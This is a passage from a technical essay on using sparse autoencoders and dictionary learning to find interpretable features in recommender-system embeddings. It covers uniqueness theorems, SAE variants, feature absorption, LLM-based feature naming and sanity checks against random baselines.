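Every method needs assumptions of this kind. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that independent factors with any continuous distribution can be scrambled in infinitely many ways, so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, yet the data look exactly the same. This works even for non-Gaussian factors because the scrambling can be nonlinear. They conclude that a method without labels needs assumptions about both the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models on images and found that random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method.

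A sparse decomposition assumes that every embedding is a weighted sum of fixed directions, which rules out nonlinear scrambling, and that each embedding needs only a few of those directions. An analyst can impose the first assumption by choosing a suitable method, but the second depends on the embeddings themselves and may be false.

### More directions than dimensions

A rotation gives only as many axes as there are dimensions, which would be 20 for the Amazon fashion products. If concepts are in superposition, the analyst needs more directions than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Mathematicians call the search for such a set of directions dictionary learning and have worked out conditions under which only one set fits the data.

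Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, begin with the easiest case, in which each item has exactly one feature. The items then lie along lines through the origin, one for each feature. Any list of equally many directions that can rebuild every item from a single direction must have one along each line, so it matches the original feature directions except in order and scale.

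If items combine up to k features, different combinations must produce different embeddings. This is the spark condition, and it holds when any 2k directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. A 20-dimensional space therefore allows at most 10 features per item. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every list of directions satisfies the condition within that limit.

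The two-dimensional film space from the beginning, with westerns along (1, −1) and documentaries along (−1, 1), fails the test because these directions are opposites and cancel. A documentary about the Old West, with 1.0 of "western" and 0.8 of "documentary", has the same embedding as a film with 0.2 of "western" and nothing else. The second description is sparser, so a method that prefers sparsity would wrongly describe the documentary as slightly western and not a documentary at all.

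Cui, Zhang and colleagues call this feature shrinking in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In another of their examples, three feature directions point 120 degrees apart, and an item contains the features in amounts of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their idealised SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0, so two features disappear. They conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In the limit where each item has at most one feature, the solution is unique and correct.

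The items must also combine the features in enough different ways. If every western in a catalogue dated from the 1950s, no method could separate the genre from the decade. One of Hillar and Sommer's theorems requires k + 1 randomly drawn items for every possible combination of k features. With 40 features in groups of three, that comes to 39,520 items, well within the 199,000 Amazon products. With 80 features in groups of four, the total rises to about 7.9 million.

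No real catalogue contains every combination, but Garfinkle and Hillar show that far fewer can be enough. For example, 1950s westerns and comic westerns can together isolate "western", because it is the only feature the two groups share. Their theorem requires many items in each group, but it also covers noisy data, with an error in the recovered directions at most proportional to the noise.

Finally, the dictionary size needs a limit, because a dictionary with one direction for every item would fit perfectly and reveal nothing. Suppose there are 40 true features that occur in groups of three, with each feature in three groups. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem guarantees the recovery of only 30 of them if the analyst allows 45 features, and none if the analyst allows 60. An SAE may do better than this worst case, but the dictionaries in use are often much too large by this standard. Kozaczuk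 and colleagues, for instance, used 300 features to look for 75 simulated modes. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result for the smallest set of features that fits, so the analyst doesn't need to know the number of features in advance.

### What survives a rotation

These theorems also answer the objection that the seventh number in an embedding depends on chance. Suppose an item's embedding is 0.7 of one direction plus 0.3 of another. Rotating the space turns both directions, but the amounts remain 0.7 and 0.3. So the sparse code, which records how much of each feature each item has, is the same for every rotation that training might have reached. Without noise, even stretching the space changes only the scale of each feature in the code.

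Hillar and Sommer illustrate this with small patches of photographs. Dictionary learning on such patches normally finds patterns that look like short edges. After a random linear map has compressed the patches to half their size, the learned directions look like random noise. But the codes still match those from the original patches, and correlating the codes with the original patches recovers the edges. Likewise, in a recommender, one can interpret a feature by looking at the items that have it, without having to interpret the 20 numbers of its direction.

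A unique solution can still be hard to find. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs repeatedly on the same data to see whether the results agreed. Their simulated data combined 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions without noise, but two runs of a standard SAE shared only 11 per cent of their active features. Two runs of an improved version shared almost 100 per cent. Part of the gain came from allowing features to take negative values, which the simulated data contained and the standard SAE could not represent.

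The improvement did not carry over to vectors from inside a language model. There, the standard SAE found fairly similar directions in each run, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only 40 per cent of the active features matched. The version that had done best in simulation did slightly worse. Nelson and colleagues also prove that codes can be unstable even when the dictionary is perfectly stable. An analyst who wants to know which features a product has should therefore compare the codes from several runs as well as the directions.

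### Sparse structure in a table of users and items

The dictionary theorems take the embeddings as given. Mu (2026), in *Sparsity Induced Identifiability in Matrix Tri-Factorisation*, starts a step earlier, with a table of relations such as the one between users and items, and models it as ASBᵀ. Each row of A lists how much of each hidden factor a user has, each row of B does the same for an item, and S records how strongly each user factor goes with each item factor. Without further assumptions, many different choices of A, S and B produce the same table.

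Mu's model is closely related to ordinary matrix factorization. If we write each entry of S as the dot product of two directions, every score in the table becomes the dot product of a user embedding and an item embedding, and each embedding is a sum of a few directions. The recovery procedure also resembles post hoc decomposition, because it first factorizes the whole table into user and item embeddings and then applies dictionary learning to each set separately.

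Under Mu's assumptions, this recovers the sparse factors up to order, sign and scale, and simulations agree with the theory. Sparse structure can therefore survive factorization and be recovered afterward. But the assumptions are demanding. Every user has the same number of factors, drawn uniformly at random, so no factor is more common than another. The amounts average zero, so users have negative amounts of factors as well as positive ones. The procedure also needs the complete table, and almost all of the Amazon table is empty.

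### Why shoppers might have sparse embeddings

Kozaczuk and colleagues give a reason to expect sparse structure. They assume K behavioural modes, each with its own purchase probabilities. Each user has a non-negative weight for every mode, and these weights add up to 1, with most of them zero. If a user is 70 per cent dog lover and 30 per cent new parent, each purchase has a 70 per cent chance of coming from the dog-lover mode and a 30 per cent chance of coming from the new-parent mode.

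Now suppose that every product has an embedding, and that a user's embedding is the average of the embeddings of their purchases. Let w₁ be the user's weight for the first mode and d₁ the average embedding of products bought in that mode, and so on for the others. The average of a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so the user's expected embedding is

u = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K.

If the dog lovers' purchases average (4, 1) and the new parents' average (1, 3), this user's expected embedding is 0.7 × (4, 1) + 0.3 × (1, 3) = (3.1, 1.6). Because most weights are zero, the embedding is a sparse sum of mode directions.

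The equation is exact only in expectation. If five of the user's ten purchases happen to come from each mode, the embedding will be nearer (2.5, 2). Longer histories reduce this error. The equation also holds under any fixed linear map applied after the averaging.

For a neural network that reads a sequence of purchases, Kozaczuk and colleagues rely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the network's internal vectors are roughly sparse sums of feature directions. They also need the average strength of those features to follow the mode weights. This condition can fail when the network's representation of one purchase depends on another, and an SAE may then find finer patterns than the modes. If the user embedding comes from a single position in the sequence rather than an average over all positions, they offer only a conjecture.

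Matrix factorization fits user embeddings to the data instead of averaging product embeddings. But if training minimises squared errors and counts every item equally, the result has a simple formula. Let r be a column with a 1 for each item the user consumed and a 0 for every other item, let the rows of V be the item embeddings, and let λ be the strength of the L2 penalty. The best user embedding is then

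u = (VᵀV + λI)⁻¹Vᵀr.

Here Vᵀr is the sum of the embeddings of the items a user consumed, and the matrix in front of it is the same for every user. The user embedding is therefore a fixed linear map of that sum, so the behavioural-mode argument applies almost unchanged. Heavy shoppers get longer embeddings because the item embeddings are summed, not averaged. The proportions also shift a little because r records whether someone bought a product but not how often.

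Many recommenders don't follow this formula exactly. If a model gives untouched items less weight than consumed ones, the matrix in front differs from user to user. In the Amazon fashion model, the sigmoid makes the weight of each purchase depend on how well the model already predicts it. The user embeddings are still roughly weighted sums of item embeddings, but the weights no longer follow the modes exactly. For these models the formula is an approximation, and the derivation doesn't show how accurate it is.

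Alfasi and colleagues' features also describe products, not users. Under squared error, the same algebra shows that a product's embedding is a sum of mode directions, each weighted by how often shoppers in that mode buy the product. The sum is sparse for a nursing dress but not for plain black socks, which every kind of shopper buys.

Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that an analyst may not be able to recover the modes from the embeddings even where the equation holds. Their simulated users had between two and six modes each, which the spark condition permits in 20 dimensions. But the researchers expect similar modes, such as "coffee connoisseur" and "home barista", to have similar directions, and even a little noise can make such modes hard to tell apart.

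### Unique directions without a meaning

The uniqueness theorems establish that only one sparse description fits the data, but not that the description corresponds to concepts people can understand.

In the newspaper data, Rohe and Zeng discarded 12 of the first 50 components they computed because a few outlying articles dominated them. A few accounts with odd histories could create a similar direction in shopping data. That direction might be very sparse and reappear in every training run, yet the products along it might have nothing recognizable in common.

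The behavioural-mode model has a related difficulty, because Kozaczuk and colleagues allow modes of any size. One could divide dog lovers into owners of puppies and owners of old dogs, or merge them with cat lovers into pet owners. All of these groupings are meaningful, but a sparse method selects among them by how compactly they encode the data. An SAE with more features than it needs may even split a mode that has only one direction, giving different groups of users their own features.

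Nelson and colleagues describe uniqueness as only a proxy for finding concepts that people recognise, and their results on the language model support this. Allowing negative amounts raised the share of active features that two runs had in common from 40 to 63 per cent. But accuracy on a test of how well the features captured concepts chosen in advance was 0.906, compared with 0.909 for the standard SAE. All the versions scored about this well, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Nelson and colleagues still regard uniqueness as the minimum requirement for claiming to have found a model's true mechanism, since two conflicting accounts can't both be correct.

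Sparse methods can also miss meaningful directions. Every film has a place on Koren and colleagues' scale from lowbrow comedies to serious drama. If most films fall near the middle, their values resemble a bell curve more than a feature that is absent from most films. A sparse method might split the scale into separate features for very silly and very serious films, or spread it across several genre features, even though a person would understand the original scale immediately.

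## How a sparse autoencoder takes trained embeddings apart

Dictionary learning theorems show when a sparse description is unique, but they don't provide a practical way to find it in a real catalogue. Alfasi and colleagues, like the other researchers who have recently decomposed recommender embeddings, use a sparse autoencoder to look for one.

Each study follows the same basic procedure. The researchers freeze a trained recommender, collect its embeddings and train the SAE on them. They then find the items or users for which each feature is strongest and use these to name the feature.

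### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an embedding x into a code f, which has one number for each feature, and the decoder turns the code into a rebuilt embedding x̂. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, use the standard version:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Multiplying x by the matrix E gives each feature a raw score. The bias b shifts the raw scores, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature is active if its value in the code is above zero. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value in the code, then adds up the results and an offset c that is the same for every embedding.

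Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the following loss, averaged over the embeddings:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt embedding. The second is the L1 penalty, which is a weight λ times the sum of the values in the code. A larger λ gives sparser codes and less accurate reconstruction. Kozaczuk and colleagues also fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise an SAE could double a direction's length and halve the corresponding values in the code, which would lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt embedding.

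Suppose an SAE for two-dimensional embeddings has three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same numbers as the decoder, every feature has a bias of −0.2, and there is no offset. For an item with the embedding (0.9, 0.1), the raw scores are

- 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.87 ≈ −0.36
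- 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−0.87) ≈ −0.54

The bias lowers these to 0.7, −0.56 and −0.74, and ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros. The code is therefore (0.7, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the embedding as 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

The negative bias removes weak activations, such as a raw score of 0.15, which often arise only because directions overlap. But it also lowers the activation of the feature that belongs in the code by 0.2, which accounts for 0.04 of the 0.05 squared error. The L1 penalty encourages this shrinkage. If λ is 0.4, raising the first value from 0.7 to 0.9 would reduce the squared error by 0.04 but increase the penalty by 0.08.

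### Controlling how many features are active

*Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage with a Top-K SAE, which keeps the k largest raw scores and sets the others to zero. In the example, keeping only the largest score and dropping the bias gives the code (0.9, 0, 0) and the rebuilt embedding (0.9, 0), which reduces the squared error to 0.01. The remaining error comes from the item's 0.1 on the second dimension, which the first feature cannot represent.

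Top-K also lets researchers set the number of active features directly, whereas with L1 they have to find a suitable λ by trial and error. In one of Klenitskiy and colleagues' film recommenders, an SAE with 2,048 features had 102 active on average when λ was 0.1, 29 at 0.2 and fewer than 3 at 0.4. Spišák and colleagues trained 144 SAEs of each type and also found the L1 version highly sensitive to λ.

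Klenitskiy and colleagues settled on 0.1, partly because the features then matched film genres best. However, the resulting codes have 102 active features, and the spark condition allows at most 32 for vectors with 64 dimensions. The uniqueness theorems therefore don't cover these codes, even if individual features are easy to read.

Top-K has its own fault. A feature that is never among the k largest receives no training signal and stays dead. Wang and colleagues add an auxiliary loss, which trains the dead features to rebuild whatever error the active features leave behind. Arviv and colleagues instead abandon Top-K and combine the L1 penalty with a penalty on each feature's average activity. If the target is ρ and the feature's average value over a batch of embeddings is p, the second penalty is

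ρ log(ρ/p) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − p))

This penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when p equals ρ. With a target of 0.05, it is about 0.09 for a feature that averages 0.2 and about 0.15 for one that averages 0.001, and it grows without limit as the average approaches zero. In the paper, the penalty is labeled KL(p‖ρ), but the formula is KL(ρ‖p). The order matters because KL(p‖ρ) would be only about 0.05 for a dead feature, one that averages zero.

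The KL penalty does not guarantee sparsity, because p is a feature's average value, not how often the feature is active. A feature with a value of 1 for one film in 20 and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.05, and so does a feature with a value of 0.05 for every film.

Alfasi and colleagues use the same two penalties. Both teams also chose their training settings to maximise a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's most strongly activating items are to one another. Alfasi and colleagues measure this similarity by the cosine between the items' original embeddings, so category labels do not influence the choice of settings. Because the settings were chosen to maximise the score, a high score in the finished SAE is partly a result of the tuning.

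### Splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, several specific features can replace a general one found in a smaller dictionary, which is called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for full stops, commas and question marks. Each of these may be readable, but the dictionary no longer has a feature for punctuation in general.

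Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stops responding to some of the cases it should cover because more specific features respond to them instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in a language model that seemed to detect words beginning with S but was inactive for "short", which had its own feature. The direction of the "short" feature included some of the "begins with S" direction, and when the researchers removed this part, the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language model SAEs they tested.

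The sparsity penalty causes absorption whenever one concept implies another, as often happens in a shop's catalogue. Suppose "women's clothing" and "dress" have directions w and d, each of length 1 and at right angles, and the embedding of a dress is w + d. A code that uses both features has a value of 1 for each, so the penalty is 2λ. But the SAE can point its dress feature along w + d, which has a length of 1.41. That feature alone, with a value of 1.41, then rebuilds the embedding perfectly for a penalty of only 1.41λ. The women's clothing feature remains active for skirts and blouses but not for dresses, so an auditor who used it to count recommendations of women's clothing would miss every dress.

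Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation in a simulation with four known features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after the Russian nesting dolls, changes the loss to discourage this. It puts the features in a fixed order and has to rebuild each embedding several times, using only the first few features, then a larger group, and finally all of them. In Alfasi and colleagues' notation, the core of the loss is

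Σₘ αₘ‖x − x̂⁽ᵐ⁾‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ is the embedding rebuilt from the first m features, and αₘ is the weight of that reconstruction. Alfasi and colleagues set m to 5, 10, 15 and so on, up to all 50 features.

Suppose the smallest group contains the women's clothing feature but not the dress feature. If absorption has switched the women's clothing feature off for dresses, this group reconstructs a dress as zero, with a squared error of 2. If the feature stays on, the error is 1. With equal weights of 1, absorption adds 1 to the loss for each dress and reduces the penalty by only 0.59λ, so it no longer lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 1.7.

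The nested loss can mix specific concepts into general features, because the smallest group of features must reconstruct each embedding without the later ones. If half of all women's clothing is dresses, a direction halfway between "women's clothing" and "women's clothing plus dress" reduces that group's average squared error from 0.5 to 0.25. The general feature then carries some "dress" even when it is active for a blouse.

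In Bussmann and colleagues' own simulation, a Matryoshka SAE recovered a hierarchy of features that a standard SAE distorted. On language models, it reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the reductions in absorption and splitting substantial but says the method does not eliminate either problem. Alfasi and colleagues write that the nested objective prevents absorption, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. They compared their Matryoshka SAE with a standard SAE of the same size on recommendation quality, but not on absorption or splitting.

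The benefit for recommenders may depend on the catalogue. Arviv and colleagues found that a four-level version made little difference on film data, perhaps because film genres do not form much of a hierarchy. On listening data from Last.fm, a music service, early features covered large audiences such as mainstream metal listeners, and later ones covered niches such as Nordic melodic death metal.

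### Rebuilding scores as well as embeddings

Researchers developed these methods mainly for language models, which pass one vector for each piece of text from layer to layer. Recommenders have separate embeddings for users and items, which affect the output only when the model combines a user with an item. A small error in an item's embedding may therefore matter a great deal for one user and not at all for another.

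In the worked example, the original score for a user at (2, 0) and the item at (0.9, 0.1) is 1.8. The L1 code rebuilds the item as (0.7, 0), which lowers the score to 1.4. The Top-K code rebuilds it as (0.9, 0), and the score stays at 1.8 even though the embedding has changed, because the user's second coordinate is 0. For a user at (0, 2), either code lowers the score from 0.2 to 0.

Arviv and colleagues add a loss that measures such changes directly. They draw a random sample S of user–item pairs, rebuild both embeddings in each pair, and pass them through the recommender's scoring function. If ŷ is the original score of a pair and ỹ is the score from the rebuilt embeddings, the prediction loss is

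(1/|S|) Σ (ŷ − ỹ)²

The total reconstruction loss is α times the squared error of the embeddings plus β times this prediction loss. Training passes the error signal back through the scoring function but updates only the SAE. This works for any scoring function with usable gradients. Arviv and colleagues applied it to matrix factorization and to a recommender that scores each pair with a small neural network. The recommendations stayed much closer to the original ones with the prediction loss than without it.

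The prediction loss also helps with models whose embedding space can be stretched without changing any score, because it compares only the scores. Arviv and colleagues combine it with squared error, so their features can still depend on how the space happens to be stretched, though less than they would under squared error alone.

Alfasi and colleagues include a similar term in their loss, which encourages the rebuilt item embeddings to keep their original dot products with the user embeddings. They decompose only the item embeddings, whereas Arviv and colleagues use one SAE for both users and items. A "horror" feature in a shared dictionary can be active for both horror films and the people who watch them.

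Listing the features that a user and an item share doesn't reliably explain a recommendation from such an SAE. When feature directions overlap, the explanation also has to include the cross-effects between different features. In the worked example, a user with 1 of the second feature and an item with 1 of the first share no feature, but their score is −0.5 because the two directions partly oppose each other.

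### A limited supply of embeddings

SAEs for recommenders also have far less training data than SAEs for language models. Running more text through a language model produces more vectors, but a recommender has only one embedding for each user and each item. Spišák and colleagues trained on 128,621 user embeddings from film data and 457,084 from music data. They went through each set 250 times, which gave them about 32 million and 114 million training examples, and they contrast this with an SAE trained on a billion language model vectors. Their totals overstate how much data they had, since nearly all of the examples were repeats.

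Kozaczuk and colleagues trained 1,024 features on the embeddings of only 6,040 film viewers. About 80 features were active for each viewer, so the average feature was active for about 470 viewers, and many must have been active for fewer. With numbers this small, a feature can more easily reflect the peculiarities of a few accounts. Recommenders that process a user's history step by step provide more training data, because they produce a separate vector at every step. Klenitskiy and colleagues train the SAE on all of these vectors, taken from users who were not in the recommender's training data.

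### How large the dictionaries are

The studies attach their SAEs to different parts of the recommender, and their dictionary sizes vary even more.

| Study | What the SAE decomposes | Dimensions | Dictionary size | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arviv and colleagues, films | User and item embeddings | 20 | 22 | 1.1 |
| Arviv and colleagues, music | User and item embeddings | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |
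| Alfasi and colleagues | Item embeddings | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Kozaczuk and colleagues, shopping | User embeddings | 128 | 512 | 4 |
| Kozaczuk and colleagues, films | User embeddings | 256 | 1,024 | 4 |
| Spišák and colleagues | User embeddings | 1,024 | 8,192 | 8 |
| Wang and colleagues | User vectors just before scoring | 64 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | Hidden-layer vectors | 64 | 2,048 | 32 |

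The table gives the size Spišák and colleagues used to interpret features, though they also tried others. Their recommender is itself an autoencoder, which compresses a user's history into an embedding and predicts scores from it. Klenitskiy and colleagues decompose the output of the first block of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

Arviv and colleagues' music SAE has 70 features for 100-dimensional embeddings, so it is not overcomplete. Apart from a fixed offset, its reconstructions lie in a space of at most 70 dimensions, so it loses any variation in the embeddings along the remaining 30 or more.

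Even a dictionary with somewhat more features than dimensions has few to spare, because a feature in these SAEs cannot have a negative value. Each feature can represent only one end of an axis, so giving each end of 20 axes its own feature takes 40. Reaching every point in a 20-dimensional space takes at least 21 non-negative features, just as covering the plane took three in the worked example. Arviv and colleagues' 22 features for films are barely above this minimum. Alfasi and colleagues' 50 are only 10 more than the 40 needed to give each end of every axis its own feature.

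The readable features that Arviv and colleagues found are therefore not evidence for or against the idea that embeddings store more concepts than they have dimensions. An SAE with 70 features could not have found 150 concepts even if the embeddings stored them.

Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that behavioural modes can overlap, or be in superposition, even if a platform has fewer modes than its embeddings have dimensions. In their view, the dictionary needs enough features for the number of modes, and nobody knows that number for real data. This weaker form of superposition still matters to the dispute about opacity, because readable directions need not line up with the dimensions.

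### Naming the features

A trained SAE produces numbered features, and most of these studies use a language model to find out what they represent. Arviv and colleagues showed GPT-4.5 the items that activated each feature most strongly and asked it to judge whether the items had a coherent theme. If they did, it supplied a short label such as "Comedy" or "Electronic".

Alfasi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the titles and category paths of each feature's 25 strongest products. They asked it for a broad label and allowed the answer "No clear concept" only as a last resort, when it could find no stable broad theme. Products in a fashion catalogue nearly always share some broad theme. The first 22 features received labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which would suit almost any group of products in the data and so are not evidence that a feature is monosemantic.

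The prompt also requires a second, more specific label, and a subtype whenever the broad label resembles an earlier one. This makes the names differ even if the features don't. Alfasi and colleagues report that later features have more specific names than early ones, and they attribute this to the Matryoshka training. If they named the features in numerical order, the prompt alone could have produced part of this pattern.

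Lists of top items also cannot reveal absorption. A women's clothing feature that doesn't activate on dresses may have 25 skirts and blouses at the top of its list and get the same name as one that covers all women's clothing. Someone has to look at products for which the feature is inactive to detect the gap.

Wang and colleagues show Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, five cases in which a feature is strongly active and ask for a one-sentence description. To test the description, they have the model use it to predict how active the feature will be in ten other cases. The feature is strongly active in five of these and inactive in the rest. The confidence score is the proportion the model classifies correctly. Human experts gave the descriptions that scored at least 0.8 an average of 3.89 out of 4 for relevance.

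But few descriptions reached 0.8. For a matrix factorization model trained on grocery purchases, 110 out of 1,009 did. Across four recommenders and four datasets, the share ranged from 9 to 23 per cent. A score of 0.8 means eight correct answers out of ten, which coin flips would reach about 5 per cent of the time. The low pass rates may partly reflect the limits of the small language model that had to write the descriptions and apply them. Even so, they suggest that a language model will describe almost any feature, and that most of these descriptions do not predict what the feature does.

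Kozaczuk and colleagues have a language model name each feature by comparing the histories of users who activate it with those of users who do not. The model also rates its confidence in each name, and the researchers exclude features that score below 0.6 when they search for audiences. Some features tracked how much a person watches rather than what they like, so the researchers relabelled these as measures of engagement.

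Item labels can also provide names for features without a language model. Klenitskiy and colleagues look for the feature that correlates best with each genre. Spišák and colleagues give their recommender a simulated user who has watched only one film, record which features activate, and repeat this for every film. They then combine the results with viewers' tags for the films, favouring tags that are distinctive to one feature over tags that apply to many.

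This method can use only existing tags, which prevents it from inventing a theme but also limits what it can describe. A feature for new parents would get the closest tag, even if none described it well. A milder version of this limit applies to language models, because they are given only titles, categories and histories. Kozaczuk and colleagues expect that richer item descriptions would make many of their low-confidence features readable, but they have not tested this.

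## Tests against known factors and random baselines

A language model can produce a plausible name for almost any feature, so a list of such names is weak evidence that an SAE has found real structure. Tests that an SAE can fail provide better evidence. Researchers can build data from known features and check whether the SAE finds them. They can also replace a learned part of the system with random numbers and see whether the results get worse. Much of this testing has been done on language models, and several of the results are unfavorable to SAEs.

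### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size, 3,200 features, and the correct target for how many should be active at once, 20. The spark condition allows up to 50 features per data point in 100 dimensions, so it did not rule out a correct answer.

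When every feature was equally common, a Top-K SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three types recovered almost none: a Matryoshka SAE, a BatchTopK SAE (which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of data points) and a JumpReLU SAE (which learns a separate threshold for each feature). The BatchTopK SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 true features. Yet all three had an explained variance of about 0.67, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector.

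In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6 per cent of data points and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four types reached an explained variance of 0.71, but Top-K recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE that behaved this way on a recommender would find popular tastes but miss niche ones, and researchers could not detect this from its reconstruction error.

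Alfasi and colleagues also use a Matryoshka SAE, but their problem may be much easier. The simulation had 32 features per dimension, while the 20-dimensional fashion embeddings would have only a few per dimension if they hold a few dozen concepts. Nobody knows how many they hold, so the simulation doesn't show that their SAE failed, but it is a reason to test it on known features.

### Random parts in place of learned ones

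With real data there are no known features to look for, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE performs when it can't learn properly. They used vectors from inside Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and built three handicapped versions of each SAE:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to use each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting position, which limits it to a turn of 37 degrees.
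- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions are random and fixed, so chance largely determines what activates a feature. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives their averages over three runs for a BatchTopK SAE with 160 active features.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
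| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Sparse probing picks the single feature that best predicts a concept, such as the language of a text, and measures its accuracy. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps feature values between words. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French. Interpretability measures how well a language model's descriptions of the features predict when they are active. Soft-frozen SAEs scored about 0.87 on this measure, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

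Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is a little too strong. The closest results in the table come from different baselines, the frozen decoder in probing and the soft-frozen decoder in editing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the random versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 of editing. Training usually helped, but it helped surprisingly little in probing and editing, the measures that people cite as evidence of meaning. They present this as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

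The size of the dictionary is part of the explanation. Among its 73,728 features, some will track almost any concept by chance. Chance matches are much less likely in an SAE with 50 features, although searching 500 product categories for the best match to each feature makes them more likely again.

### Readable features from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They replaced the learned weights of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on both the trained and the randomised models, had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, and measured how well the descriptions predicted the words that activated the features.

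In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap between them was wider in the smallest model. Scores fell close to chance only in a stricter control that gave every occurrence of every word a new random vector.

Text has structure that a random network can pass on. The word "dog" enters such a network as the same vector each time, so an SAE can find a "dog" feature even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. But features from random models tended to respond to only one word or a few, while those from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can't establish that SAEs find something extra in a trained model.

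An untrained matrix factorization resembles the fresh-noise control more than the random language model, because each item's embedding starts as random numbers unrelated to the item. Features from it would group products arbitrarily, so beating this baseline would be easy and would prove little.

A closer equivalent of the random language model is a random projection of the purchase records. An analyst could multiply each product's column of buyers by a random matrix to get 20 numbers. This involves no training but roughly preserves which products share buyers. If an SAE found equally readable features in these projections, the trained embeddings would still contain meaningful structure, but it would come from the purchase data rather than from the recommender's training.

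### Whether different seeds give the same features

An SAE starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If its features describe the embeddings, training with a different seed should produce similar features.

In language models, the random seed often makes a large difference to which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features in the small model Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE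 had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear, accurate descriptions, so being readable does not guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE.

How consistently features reappear across training runs depends heavily on the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-K SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and looked for each feature of one SAE in all the others. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. For SAEs with an L1 penalty and a similar number of active features, the figures were 81 per cent and 0.3 per cent. However, the L1 SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 0.833 of the variance compared with 0.892 for the Top-K SAEs.

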